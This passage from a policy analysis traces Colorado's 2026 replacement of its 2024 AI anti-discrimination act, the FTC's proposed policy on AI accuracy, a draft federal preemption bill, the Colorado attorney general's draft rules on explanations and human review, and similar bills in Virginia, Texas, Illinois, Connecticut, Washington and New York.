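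Another amendment postponed the repeal of the 2024 Act until 1 January 2027, apart from some provisions such as those on rulemaking. The bill as introduced had no general start date, so it would have repealed the Act as soon as Polis signed it. Read literally, the final version left the Act in force from 30 June until the end of the year. This had no practical effect, because only the attorney general could enforce the Act and the April order prevented that.

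### Discrimination claims under existing law

The 2026 Act relies on Colorado's existing discrimination laws and does not itself define or forbid algorithmic discrimination. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" under those laws when a covered system materially influences a consequential decision. The court then divides responsibility by fault, on the terms in the March proposal.

This mostly confirms existing law for deployers, since an employer can already be liable for a discriminatory rule whether a manager or a program applies it.

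The clause could matter more for developers. Discrimination laws usually bind the employer, landlord or lender who makes the decision, and it is less clear when an applicant can sue the company that supplied the software. xAI cited *Mobley v. Workday* as an example of the current disputes. In that case, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's claim against Workday, a software company, to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent for employers. Colorado's clause gives an applicant a more direct argument for suing the developer.

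How much the clause helps is uncertain, and the courts will have to decide. The Act also states that it creates no new private right of action, so a developer could argue that the clause only divides liability that another law already imposes.

### What the repeal did to each claim

xAI and the Justice Department aimed their complaints at a law that the 2026 Act replaces. The table shows how much of each claim could carry over.

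| Claim | What the 2026 Act removed | What xAI could still challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Forced changes to Grok | Duty of reasonable care | Very little |
| Compelled disclosure | Statements about discrimination risks and bias testing | Documentation of uses, training data and known limits |
| Regulation outside Colorado | Duty of care towards residents wherever they are | Duties to customers that do business in Colorado |
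| Excessive burden on commerce | Any need to retrain or test for bias | Cost of documents and records |
| Vagueness | "Algorithmic discrimination", "historical discrimination", "reasonable care" | "Materially influence", "within a reasonable time" |
| Equal protection | Duty of care and diversity exemption | Probably nothing |

The disclosure claim has the best chance of surviving, but the new law weakens it. Developers must now describe their product's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, rather than take a position on what counts as discrimination. These descriptions are much closer to the factual information that courts have allowed states to require.

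xAI would also lose its example of the Coloradan at a distant clinic. Under the 2026 Act, a developer owes documents to deployers, and a deployer is by definition someone doing business in Colorado. If the health care company has no business in the state, xAI owes it nothing.

The public version of Grok may now be exempt altogether, because the Act keeps the March proposal's exclusion for general-purpose chatbots. The exclusion requires a ban on consequential uses, and xAI's consumer terms come close to one. xAI's business products would still be covered when the company sells them for decisions about loans, insurance or jobs.

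The repeal affects the federal government most, because equal protection was its only claim. Courts normally dismiss a request to block a law that no longer exists, and the 2026 Act contains neither of the provisions the department attacked. To continue, the department would probably have to challenge disparate-impact liability under Colorado's older discrimination laws, which apply to decisions made by people as well as software.

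## Federal policy and Colorado's rules since the law was signed, June to December 2026

Repealing the 2024 Act removed nearly everything the Justice Department had challenged in court, but federal criticism of Colorado continued. On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy in which it repeated the accusation that the state was making companies distort their AI systems. By then, members of Congress had drafted a bill to override some state AI laws. Colorado Attorney General Weiser's office was about to propose rules that would restore some of what legislators had just removed.

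### The FTC's theory of deception

The December order gave the FTC until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, nearly four months late and only as a proposal. The commission had voted 2–0 to publish it, and the public had until 31 July to comment.

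The FTC's argument starts from the belief that people generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions and recommendations, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Companies encourage customers to expect accuracy when they advertise how well their products work. If a company then steers the outputs towards another goal without telling anyone, the FTC argues, it may be deceiving its customers, even if it only wanted to comply with a state law. A state can't make a company break federal law, so a state law that requires such steering is, according to the FTC (2026), "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

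Part of this is sound. If the company that sells scoring software to the Denver retailer advertised its scores as the best available prediction of job performance, then quietly raised every woman's score, it would mislead the retailer whatever its motive. But removing a disparity can make scores more accurate, as deleting the employment-gap rule did in the hiring example. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, complained that the FTC treats every attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy (NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*).

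ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objected that the FTC had misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. A developer's choices shape a model throughout its training, as xAI's complaint against Colorado showed, so there is no neutral original output for the FTC to measure steering against.

The FTC's argument for preemption is weaker than its argument for deception. The FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by being truthful about its model's aims. A company could therefore obey both laws by adjusting its system to satisfy a state and telling its customers that it had done so. The FTC would have to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. That is hard because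 the federal offence is concealment, and Colorado has not asked companies to conceal anything.

The FTC also did not make clear which Colorado law it meant. It wrote in its press release that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models, but in its summary it called the Act "recently revised". The 2024 Act remained on the books until the end of the year, but nobody could enforce it. If the FTC meant the 2026 Act, the description is wrong, because that Act does not require companies to change any output or to prevent discrimination. The trade site PPC Land ran the headline *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, but the 2026 Act has no rule on bias.

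The theory could still reach Colorado's older civil rights law, on which the 2026 Act relies. The ACLU (2026) objected that the FTC wanted to hold companies liable for trying to comply with state nondiscrimination laws. A developer that changed its software to avoid a disparate impact claim in Colorado might then face a federal deception claim, and might decide to leave a biased system unchanged. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

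Steptoe noted that even a final statement would be guidance rather than a rule. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court. The proposal therefore did Colorado little direct harm, but it is some evidence that repeal would not satisfy the federal government. Repeal also had not led to the release of the state's leftover broadband money by the end of September.

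### What a federal preemption bill would reach

Congress can override state AI laws, a power the FTC probably lacks. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would expire after three years.

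The draft mainly concerns the most powerful models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards, according to the office. It also said the bill would preempt a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data.

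The draft does not affect most of Colorado's 2026 Act, because it leaves state laws on the use of AI in place. Those laws include the requirements that the Denver retailer tell applicants it uses scoring software, explain a rejection and have a manager review one.

The duties of the software company are harder to classify. It must describe the categories of data it used to train the product, which resembles the California requirement that Trahan's office expected to fall. Colorado could answer that this duty doesn't regulate development, because a company can train its model however it likes and must provide the description only to customers who use the product for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. I think Colorado has the stronger argument, but a company could bring a respectable case against the requirement.

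If Colorado lost, the duties that survived would also be weaker, because a retailer that bought its software can explain a rejection only as well as the developer has explained the software.

The 2024 Act would have been considerably more exposed to the draft, because developers would have met much of its duty of reasonable care while building and testing a model. The rewrite gave Colorado some protection on this point, although the draft appeared three weeks after Polis signed the new law.

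AI safety groups opposed the preemption clause and expected it to reach further than its sponsors said. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the bill gave too little protection to justify overriding the states.

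A few days earlier, Trump had issued an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models. The order had no bearing on software that sorts job applicants, but the White House's March framework did, because it called on Congress to preempt state laws by the end of the year.

Obernolte and Trahan released their text to collect comments before introducing it. Any bill this Congress does not pass lapses when the term ends in early January 2027, so the members elected in November would have to start again. Until Congress passes such a bill, it leaves Colorado's law in place.

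### When software "materially influences" a decision

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to make rules on explanations and consumer rights before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). Weiser's Department of Law took informal suggestions until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. The draft also covers a separate Colorado law on chatbot safety.

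The most important question was how large a part software must play in a decision before the Act applies. The software's output has to be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and has to affect the outcome. In July, before the draft appeared, the technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked for a higher threshold, warning that the wording could disrupt routine business and employment operations.

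The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when a factor is trivial and asked the public to choose between them. Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, a factor can count as trivial if other information, independent of the software, played a significantly larger role.

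Under both standards, the software is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if it produced something like a score or ranking about the person, the decision-maker saw that output or used it to screen what they saw, and the decision agreed with it. The business then has to show otherwise, and the standards differ in what evidence it can use. Under Standard 1, it can point to signs that the software didn't affect the decision-maker's judgement, such as a written decision that predates the score. Under Standard 2, it can show that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority reviewed substantial other information that supported the same result.

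For the Denver retailer, the choice could decide whether the Act applies at all:

| What the manager does | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the 40 applications that the software ranks highest | Covers those screened out | Covers those screened out |
| Reads every application with its score alongside, and agrees with the scores | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Writes down a choice, then looks at the scores | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
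| Rejects somebody the software recommended | No presumption | No presumption |

A revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce submission. This was a substantial win for business. The second row of the table probably describes a lot of hiring, and a manager who sees a low score before reading an application may read it less generously. Standard 2 depends on whether the manager did real work on the file, which is easier to document than whether the score affected how they read the application.

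Crenshaw still wanted the presumption narrowed. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software shouldn't have to disprove its influence, since agreement doesn't show that the software caused the decision. That is true, but only the employer knows how it reached the decision. An applicant could hardly prove influence, so it seems reasonable to make the employer produce its records.

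### The return of reasons

Legislators had dropped the 2024 Act's requirement that companies give the principal reasons for a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore it by requiring companies to state the specific "principal reason(s)" for an adverse outcome. Citing an applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough, but citing "internal standards or policies" would not.

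Further requirements would apply depending on how the software worked:

- If it drew an inference, the company would have to name the inference and the data behind it. The draft's example is a job applicant whom an employer rejects because software guessed at the applicant's socioeconomic status from work history and location.
- If it produced a score, the company would have to disclose the score. A landlord who charged two months' rent as a deposit instead of one might have to tell the tenant that software had put the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100.
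- If one fact led to automatic rejection, the company would have to identify that fact.

A company that couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision would be breaking the law. This gives deployers a reason to avoid products that nobody can explain, which the text of the Act alone does not give them.

The applicant whom the Denver retailer rejected, who had a one-year employment gap because she was caring for a child, would learn more under this draft than the March proposal guaranteed. The retailer would have to tell her if the gap had ruled her out automatically. If the gap had only lowered her score, she would get the score and a fairly specific reason, though the retailer would have some room to be vague because the draft accepts phrases like "length of employment." She still would not learn whether the software rejected more women than men.

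Weiser has a good legal basis for much of this. The Act requires the attorney general to write rules on what these explanations must contain, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted. But a company could argue that legislators dropped the requirement to give principal reasons when they replaced the earlier law, and that the attorney general can't restore it by rule.

Under the draft, a company would also have to identify each source of its data by name, including data brokers, courts, schools and social media companies, and trace data from a broker back to its original source. Crenshaw reported that the October text kept the duty to name sources and presumed that a company knows where its vendors get their data. The Chamber wanted companies to name only categories of sources, and argued that the Act's reference to "types, categories, and sources" of data would make little sense if companies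 had to name every source. I don't find that persuasive, because "credit score" is a category of data, while the agency that supplied the score is its source. The Chamber's practical objection is better. A retailer that buys software from one company, which buys data from another, may have no way to find out where the second company got the data.

### When a person has to look again

The Act entitles people to human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable", but doesn't specify when a review costs too much. The August draft lists seven factors for deciding this, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the size of the business and the cost of the review. The business must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review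 is reasonable unless it is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result.

In the draft's main example, a company uses software to decide which low-income tenants can renew their leases. The software predicts that one tenant won't pay, and the company refuses to renew the lease. The tenant asks for the data and finds a list of rule violations, with no mention that investigations had cleared the tenant of some of them.

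The reviewer must first decide what kind of review could help. Running the software again would not, because it would still lack the results of the investigations, so the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. The reviewer then considers cost. Because the tenant could lose a home, the company must carry out the review unless it can prove one of the exceptions.

In a second version, the data is correct and the tenant has a perfect record, which suggests a fault in the software. The company would have to check the software and, if it couldn't fix the fault, decide the case again from the evidence. In a third example, a shop refuses somebody a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the shop's cutoff, and doesn't have to do anything more.

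The draft doesn't specify whether a job is a basic human need. If it isn't, the Denver retailer with 460 rejected applicants would have to weigh the seven considerations and be ready to defend its decision. It might reasonably offer most applicants a quick check and give a full review to those who point to a specific mistake.

The reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or, where feasible, that person's subordinate, and could not use automated decision-making technology to help. The company would have to answer within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the decision in the meantime. Suspending a decision is harder for a job that somebody else has started than for a lease.

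Crenshaw argued that the October version still went beyond the Act, which the Chamber says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the Act also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant evidence. The October version's ban on using software in a review does appear to go beyond the Act.

### Asking developers about tests they never ran

In its August notice, the Department of Law also asked whether developers should have to disclose what tests they had run and the results, and whether they should have to say so if they had run none. The draft rules did not include this idea. Because the Act is limited to known risks, it still favours developers that never test for bias.

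A rule like that would not force anyone to test, but it would let a retailer choosing between two products see that one developer had compared its results for men and women and the other had not. It would restore part of the incentive to test that disappeared with the duty of reasonable care, with little burden on developers who already test. It would also invite the compelled-speech argument that xAI made against the 2024 Act, although a company's disclosure that it has run no tests is a straightforward statement of fact.

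### The October hearing

The department held its public hearing on 26 October, in Denver and by video. Technology, banking and other business groups complained that the rules might conflict with existing laws and that they had too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Act was due to take effect in about two months, and the department had not yet released the final rules.

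The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. In a letter with the October draft, Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding and did not define "egregious" or "intentional." The Chamber also wanted an estimate of the rules' cost, which the department had not published.

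The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the rules on automated decisions a positive step but said that companies could use some provisions to escape responsibility. EPIC reported that its lawyer, Kara Williams, repeated this at the hearing.

Each side had some grounds for its complaint. The October draft made it easier for companies to stay outside the Act, but it gave those still covered detailed duties that the legislature had not spelled out. An employer might find it cheaper to have managers read more applications than to write hundreds of explanations, which would be a decent result if the managers read the applications properly.

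No final version of the rules is known as of early December. Davis Polk told clients that the Act starts on 1 January, provided the attorney general finishes the rules by then. The attorney general's page gives the date without that condition, and businesses would be unwise to count on a delay.

### The position on 1 January 2027

From that day, the 2026 Act's duties on documentation, notice, explanation, correction and human review all apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, that the Act has no size exemption and covers nonprofits. A ten-person property company that would have been exempt from much of the 2024 Act's paperwork must therefore give applicants the same explanations as a national landlord.

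The April court order prevents the state from punishing anyone who ignores these duties, so Weiser's promise of lenient enforcement adds little for now. The promise would matter once the order lapsed, if his office still honoured it.

The order does not stop individuals from suing under Colorado's discrimination laws, so the 2026 Act's rules on dividing liability in those cases may have practical effect before its requirements for notices and explanations do.

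Term limits require Polis and Weiser to leave their present offices on 12 January 2027, eleven days after the Act takes effect. Weiser's successor will replace him in the lawsuit under federal court rules and should be bound by the April order as he is. The promise to pursue only egregious violations was a statement of policy by Weiser's office, so the next attorney general can drop it. The next attorney general can also rewrite the rules after another round of public comment.

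## What other states did with Colorado's model

Legislators in other states set out to copy a much stricter law than the one Colorado's next attorney general will inherit. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who had worked with Rodriguez on matching bills in 2024, went on to lead regular video calls among legislators from nearly every state. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) that members of the group planned to introduce similar bills in at least a dozen states that year. Pluribus News, which covers state politics, described Maroney's 2024 bill as a model for Colorado's.

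### How many bills, and how many laws

MultiState identified three features that the bills shared: a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments, and notice to people affected by important decisions. The first two were the core of the 2024 Act, and the March proposal dropped both.

In March 2025, Rogers (2025), writing for the tracking service BillTrack50, found the term "algorithmic discrimination" in 24 bills and impact assessments in 21. *The State of State AI*, a review by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, used a broader category. It found that 11% of the 210 bills it tracked that year dealt with high-risk AI or automated decisions. Five of these advanced beyond one chamber, and 19 never got past introduction.

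IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 19 active bills on automated or consequential decisions in nine states as of 3 March 2026, two weeks before Colorado's working group released its proposal. This counts a bill and its companion in the other chamber as one. New York had five of them. Some of the 19 lacked Colorado's duty of care, so the total is also an upper limit on the number of bills that followed Colorado's model.

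One bill of this kind, Virginia's HB 2094, passed a legislature outside Colorado, but the governor vetoed it. No other state enacted one in 2025, and the reviews of the 2026 sessions cited below list none.

Few of the bills were exact copies. Rogers noted that Illinois's SB 2203 would have let individuals sue, that the Illinois and Hawaii bills exempted businesses with fewer than 25 employees instead of Colorado's 50, and that New York's bill required independent audits. The 2024 Act's terms also spread to laws that did not impose its duties. Gluck and colleagues found that "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" influenced 2025 laws in Utah and Montana, both run by Republicans.

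### Virginia's veto

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. Like the 2024 Act, it required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to run risk-management programmes (WilmerHale, *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia*, 2025). It also exempted efforts to increase diversity.

Virginia's bill was narrower than Colorado's act. It covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously" make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one, wording that the law firm Ogletree Deakins thought limited its scope significantly. A company selling software that scores job applicants could have argued that it intended the software to assist a manager, not to work autonomously. The privacy group EPIC opposed the bill because of gaps like this, calling it "full of loopholes and exemptions" in *Virginia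 Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025). Industry groups opposed it because they thought it would stifle innovation.

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. In his message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy and that the bill would place an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". He mentioned neither Colorado nor federal policy and did not estimate the cost. The veto fitted the Trump administration's deregulatory stance, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observed in *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill*, but a Republican governor who had campaigned on business growth could have made the same decision without any prompting. The veto came two months before the House moratorium and nearly nine months before the December order.

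The bill's sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, said it would have prevented companies from using AI "to discriminate in Virginia", according to *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*. Virginia did not revive the idea even after Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced Youngkin in January 2026. The state's main law on the subject that year, HB 797, only requires a legislative commission to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups.

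### Texas, Illinois and California

Texas began its 2025 session with HB 1709, a bill much closer to Colorado's. It would have banned some uses of AI and, as Rogers noted, set penalties of up to $200,000 per violation. Its replacement, HB 149, was much lighter on companies, and MultiState headlined its March 2025 analysis "Private Sector Gets a Reprieve". The state enacted HB 149 that June.

HB 149 forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Suppose the Denver retailer uses its scoring software at a store in Dallas and still rejects anyone with a year-long employment gap. This rule excludes more women than men, but the retailer adopted it out of habit. The retailer would not violate HB 149, though a rejected woman could still sue under federal employment law.

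Texas borrowed one of the 2024 Act's protections for business. A company has a defence if it cures a violation and otherwise follows a recognised risk-management framework, similar to Colorado's defence for companies that found and fixed their own mistakes. Gluck and colleagues describe strong opposition that year to broad frameworks like Colorado's from industry and free-market advocates who warned of lost competitiveness and "EU-style" regulation. Texas had changed course by March, before Congress took up the moratorium.

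The same gap rule could violate Illinois law. Under a 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, employers commit a violation if their use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if they didn't intend it. They must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI. The amendment covers only employment and requires no impact assessment. It passed in the same season as Colorado's Act, so it was not a reaction to Colorado's later difficulties.

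Illinois kept liability for unintended effects, the feature of Colorado's law that Trump attacked, by placing it in an ordinary civil rights statute instead of a new AI framework. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) calls the Illinois law "notice-focused", a description that leaves out this liability.

California acted through two agencies. Its privacy regulator began work on rules for automated decisions before Colorado passed its Act, but scaled back its plans in the spring of 2025. Its civil rights agency adopted separate rules that let employers accused of discrimination cite audits of their software in their defence. Some lawyers told Bloomberg that this was a "backdoor mandate" for audits, because an employer without one would look careless.

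Colorado later seems to have learned from California. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) that the uses exempt from Colorado's 2026 Act resemble those in California's 2025 regulations.

### Connecticut's three attempts

Connecticut is the most informative case because the same senator, Maroney, raised the subject three years in a row. His 2024 bill, which closely resembled Colorado's, passed the Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto it.

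Maroney tried again in 2025 with another broad bill, SB 2. He offered to replace its mandatory duties with incentives for companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the version the Senate passed on 14 May 2025 contained neither the duties nor the incentives, according to MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates*. The Senate had removed the reference to algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care, CT Mirror (2025) reported. The bill had defined algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same words as Colorado's law. "I'm disappointed I didn't do the work necessary to build a bigger coalition," Maroney told Pluribus News. Even the reduced bill failed, again under threat of a veto.

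Lamont said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". MultiState understood him to fear that Connecticut and Colorado would be the only states with broad obligations on deployers. This is the clearest instance of Colorado's example counting against a bill in another state, and it came seven months before the December order. Lamont did not cite evidence that Colorado's law had harmed anyone, and he could not have, because the law had not taken effect.

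Connecticut's third attempt to regulate AI succeeded. Maroney's initial 2026 proposal covered automated employment decisions and would have given rejected applicants an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. It also included an AI policy office and a programme for testing products under lighter rules, both meant to address Lamont's concern about attracting AI companies (MultiState's *Connecticut Scales Back AI Regulation in Third Legislative Push*).

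The final law, SB 5, has more limited employment rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes them as "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment". From October 2027, an employer must tell applicants that it uses such software, the software's name and purpose, and what personal data it uses. The law applies only where the software "meaningfully alters" the outcome, a higher threshold than the 2024 Act's. The attorney general enforces the notice rules and, until the end of 2027, may give companies 60 days to cure a violation.

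SB 5 also amends the state's human rights law. An employer cannot defeat a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. This keeps a little of what Maroney offered in 2025, since it rewards testing without requiring it.

Connecticut's legislature gave SB 5 final approval on 1 May 2026, the day Rodriguez introduced Colorado's replacement bill. Connecticut legislators could have read the March proposal by then, but they had abandoned the discrimination duty a year earlier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) listed Connecticut among the states that had legislated on AI "notwithstanding" Trump's order.

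### The 2026 sessions

Washington State legislators introduced HB 2157 on 12 January 2026, a month after the December order. It had 19 sponsors, all Democrats. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and its exemption for companies testing their own systems closely matched Colorado's. It last moved on 19 February, when the House set it aside (LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026)). That was almost four weeks before the working group released its proposal, so the proposal cannot have been the reason. The December order may have made the sponsors' colleagues less willing to vote for the bill.

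New York went furthest in the other direction. Its Senate passed Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act in June 2025, but the bill died in the Assembly in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. Gonzalez held a hearing a week later and amended the bill in late May. The Senate passed it again, and it reached the Assembly on 3 June (BillTrack50's *NY S01169*). By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit and Colorado had repealed its Act.

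The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 1169--B*, is stricter than the 2024 Act in most respects:

- Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and both must pay for regular audits, normally by an independent auditor.
- Deployers must file impact assessments with a state agency and have a person review every consequential decision made with a high-risk system, whether or not anyone appeals.
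- If the attorney general sues and the company asks the court to dismiss the case, the court must presume that the AI system broke the law. Colorado's presumption had favoured companies that followed the rules.

It is also more exposed to federal attack. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covers "unjustified" differences, not just "unlawful" ones, so Bullock's defence of Colorado's wording would not apply. Its exemption for widening an applicant pool to increase diversity would be easier to use but harder to defend, because it lacks Colorado's "sole purpose" condition.

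*Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) records that in January industry groups, not the bill's supporters, brought up Colorado's difficulties. Chris Gilrein of TechNet, a trade association, said Colorado's law had been so hard to implement because it divided responsibility between developers and deployers. Gonzalez replied that her bill holds each one accountable for the part of the process it controls.

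The industry witnesses also argued that existing discrimination law was adequate and that the country needed a national AI standard. Senator Michelle Hinchey told them that both claims could not be true. I don't think they strictly conflict, since a company can be content with today's law and still fear fifty new state laws, but it is fair to ask what the national standard would be for. Gonzalez answered the first argument by citing cases she said existing law had failed to prevent, including an Amazon tool that kept women from first-round interviews.

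One exchange suggests that businesses might accept impact assessments in some circumstances. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance opposed independent audits because the profession has no settled standards. She instead recommended impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which many companies already use for privacy and security. Two months later, Colorado's working group removed both of those duties. Pensyl may have been offering the lesser burden to avoid the greater one, but a legislator might be able to secure impact assessments by proposing audits.

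New York's legislature adjourned in early June without the Assembly having passed the bill. The AI measures it did pass dealt with particular uses, such as companion chatbots and pricing based on personal data (MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026)). In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia, listed no laws enacted that year in its civil liberties and consumer protection category.

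Legislators elsewhere worked on other kinds of AI bills. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which at least a dozen became law. Illinois followed California and New York in regulating the most advanced models and added mandatory outside audits from 2028. None of these reviews names a state that withdrew or rewrote a bill because of Colorado's March proposal. Most legislatures had finished or nearly finished for the year when Polis signed the 2026 Act on 14 May, so they had little time to do so.

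### Three readings of the rewrite

Some observers see Colorado's experience as a warning against broad duties. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued this as early as March 2025. Rogers quotes his complaint that other states were "piling in" although Colorado, after months of talks, still could not work out how to apply its law. Colorado's repeal of the law fourteen months later strengthened the argument. A legislator can reasonably conclude that a duty of care with undefined terms will lead to years of negotiation.

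The Act failed for political reasons. Nobody ever had to comply with it, so it produced no evidence about what compliance would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. The New York Senate voted for a stricter bill even though it had seen most of this history.

A more hopeful reading is that Colorado found a template that businesses will accept. The new bill passed with few votes against it, and Axios suggested in May that it could become a model for other states. Jennifer Betts, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg that legislatures had "coalesced" around telling people how companies use AI to make decisions about them. Colorado's law also offers people more than the other notice laws do because it covers housing, credit and health care as well as jobs, and lets people ask for human review.

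I doubt the bargain will transfer easily. Colorado's businesses accepted explanations and human review when the alternative was a stricter law due to take effect in June. A state without such a law cannot make that threat. Connecticut, which had none, first proposed requiring explanations and appeals but ended with notices. Dougherty, the union leader who supported Colorado's compromise, had told other states not to copy it.

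On the third reading, the rewrite holds few lessons for other states because they had already moved away from Colorado's original model. The dates support this reading best. Gluck and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that legislators had shifted from broad frameworks "toward narrower, disclosure-based measures". By then, Texas had dropped its Colorado-style bill and Connecticut had dropped its discrimination duty. These dates indicate that Colorado followed other states, though Engine writes that Colorado "led that retreat".

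This reading explains less about 2027. Supporters of a discrimination duty have lost their only example of a state that had enacted one, and opponents in New York or Washington State will mention that.

### Learning from Colorado or fear of Washington

Bloomberg's article attributes the shift to disclosure partly to White House efforts to preempt state laws and partly to lobbying by technology companies. It quotes no legislator who cited the White House efforts as a reason. The only legislator it quotes is Rodriguez, who said the new law balanced consumer protection against the burden on business.

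The timing doesn't show whether legislators in other states were reacting to Colorado's troubles or to federal pressure, because both grew over the same period. Congress debated its moratorium in the same month that Colorado's first repair bill failed. Trump named Colorado's law in December, while the state was renegotiating it, and the Justice Department went to court three weeks before the repeal passed. A legislator who dropped a discrimination duty in February 2026 could have been reacting to either.

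They are also hard to separate in principle, because part of what other states learned from Colorado is that the federal government may sue over such a law. The people involved overlap too. Ball, who had cited Colorado as a warning in March 2025, joined the White House soon afterwards and helped write its AI Action Plan.

Comparing types of law is more useful than comparing dates for judging whether legislators were simply afraid of Washington. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that states introduced more AI bills than ever in early 2026, with the December order already in force, and increased their scrutiny of the most advanced models. The leaked draft of that order had attacked California's law on such models by name. Legislators who were simply afraid should have held back on all AI regulation.

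So a general fear of federal retaliation does not explain the retreat well. A narrower fear might, because the final order singled out only the law on algorithmic discrimination, and its recommendations to Congress spared child safety, the subject of many chatbot laws. Business support also varied. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill on advanced models, while no comparable company campaigned for Colorado's 2024 Act. Legislators' explanations of their votes would be the best evidence, but few explanations are available, and those from Youngkin and Lamont concern start-ups, innovation and patchworks of regulation.

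### What each provision offers a legislator

States have tried enough variations that a legislator drafting a bill in 2027 can compare them. Each row below describes only the new duties, since existing discrimination laws still apply.

| Law or bill | Discrimination | Testing for bias | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Reasonable care, including unintended effects | Required | On appeal, if technically feasible | Attorney general |
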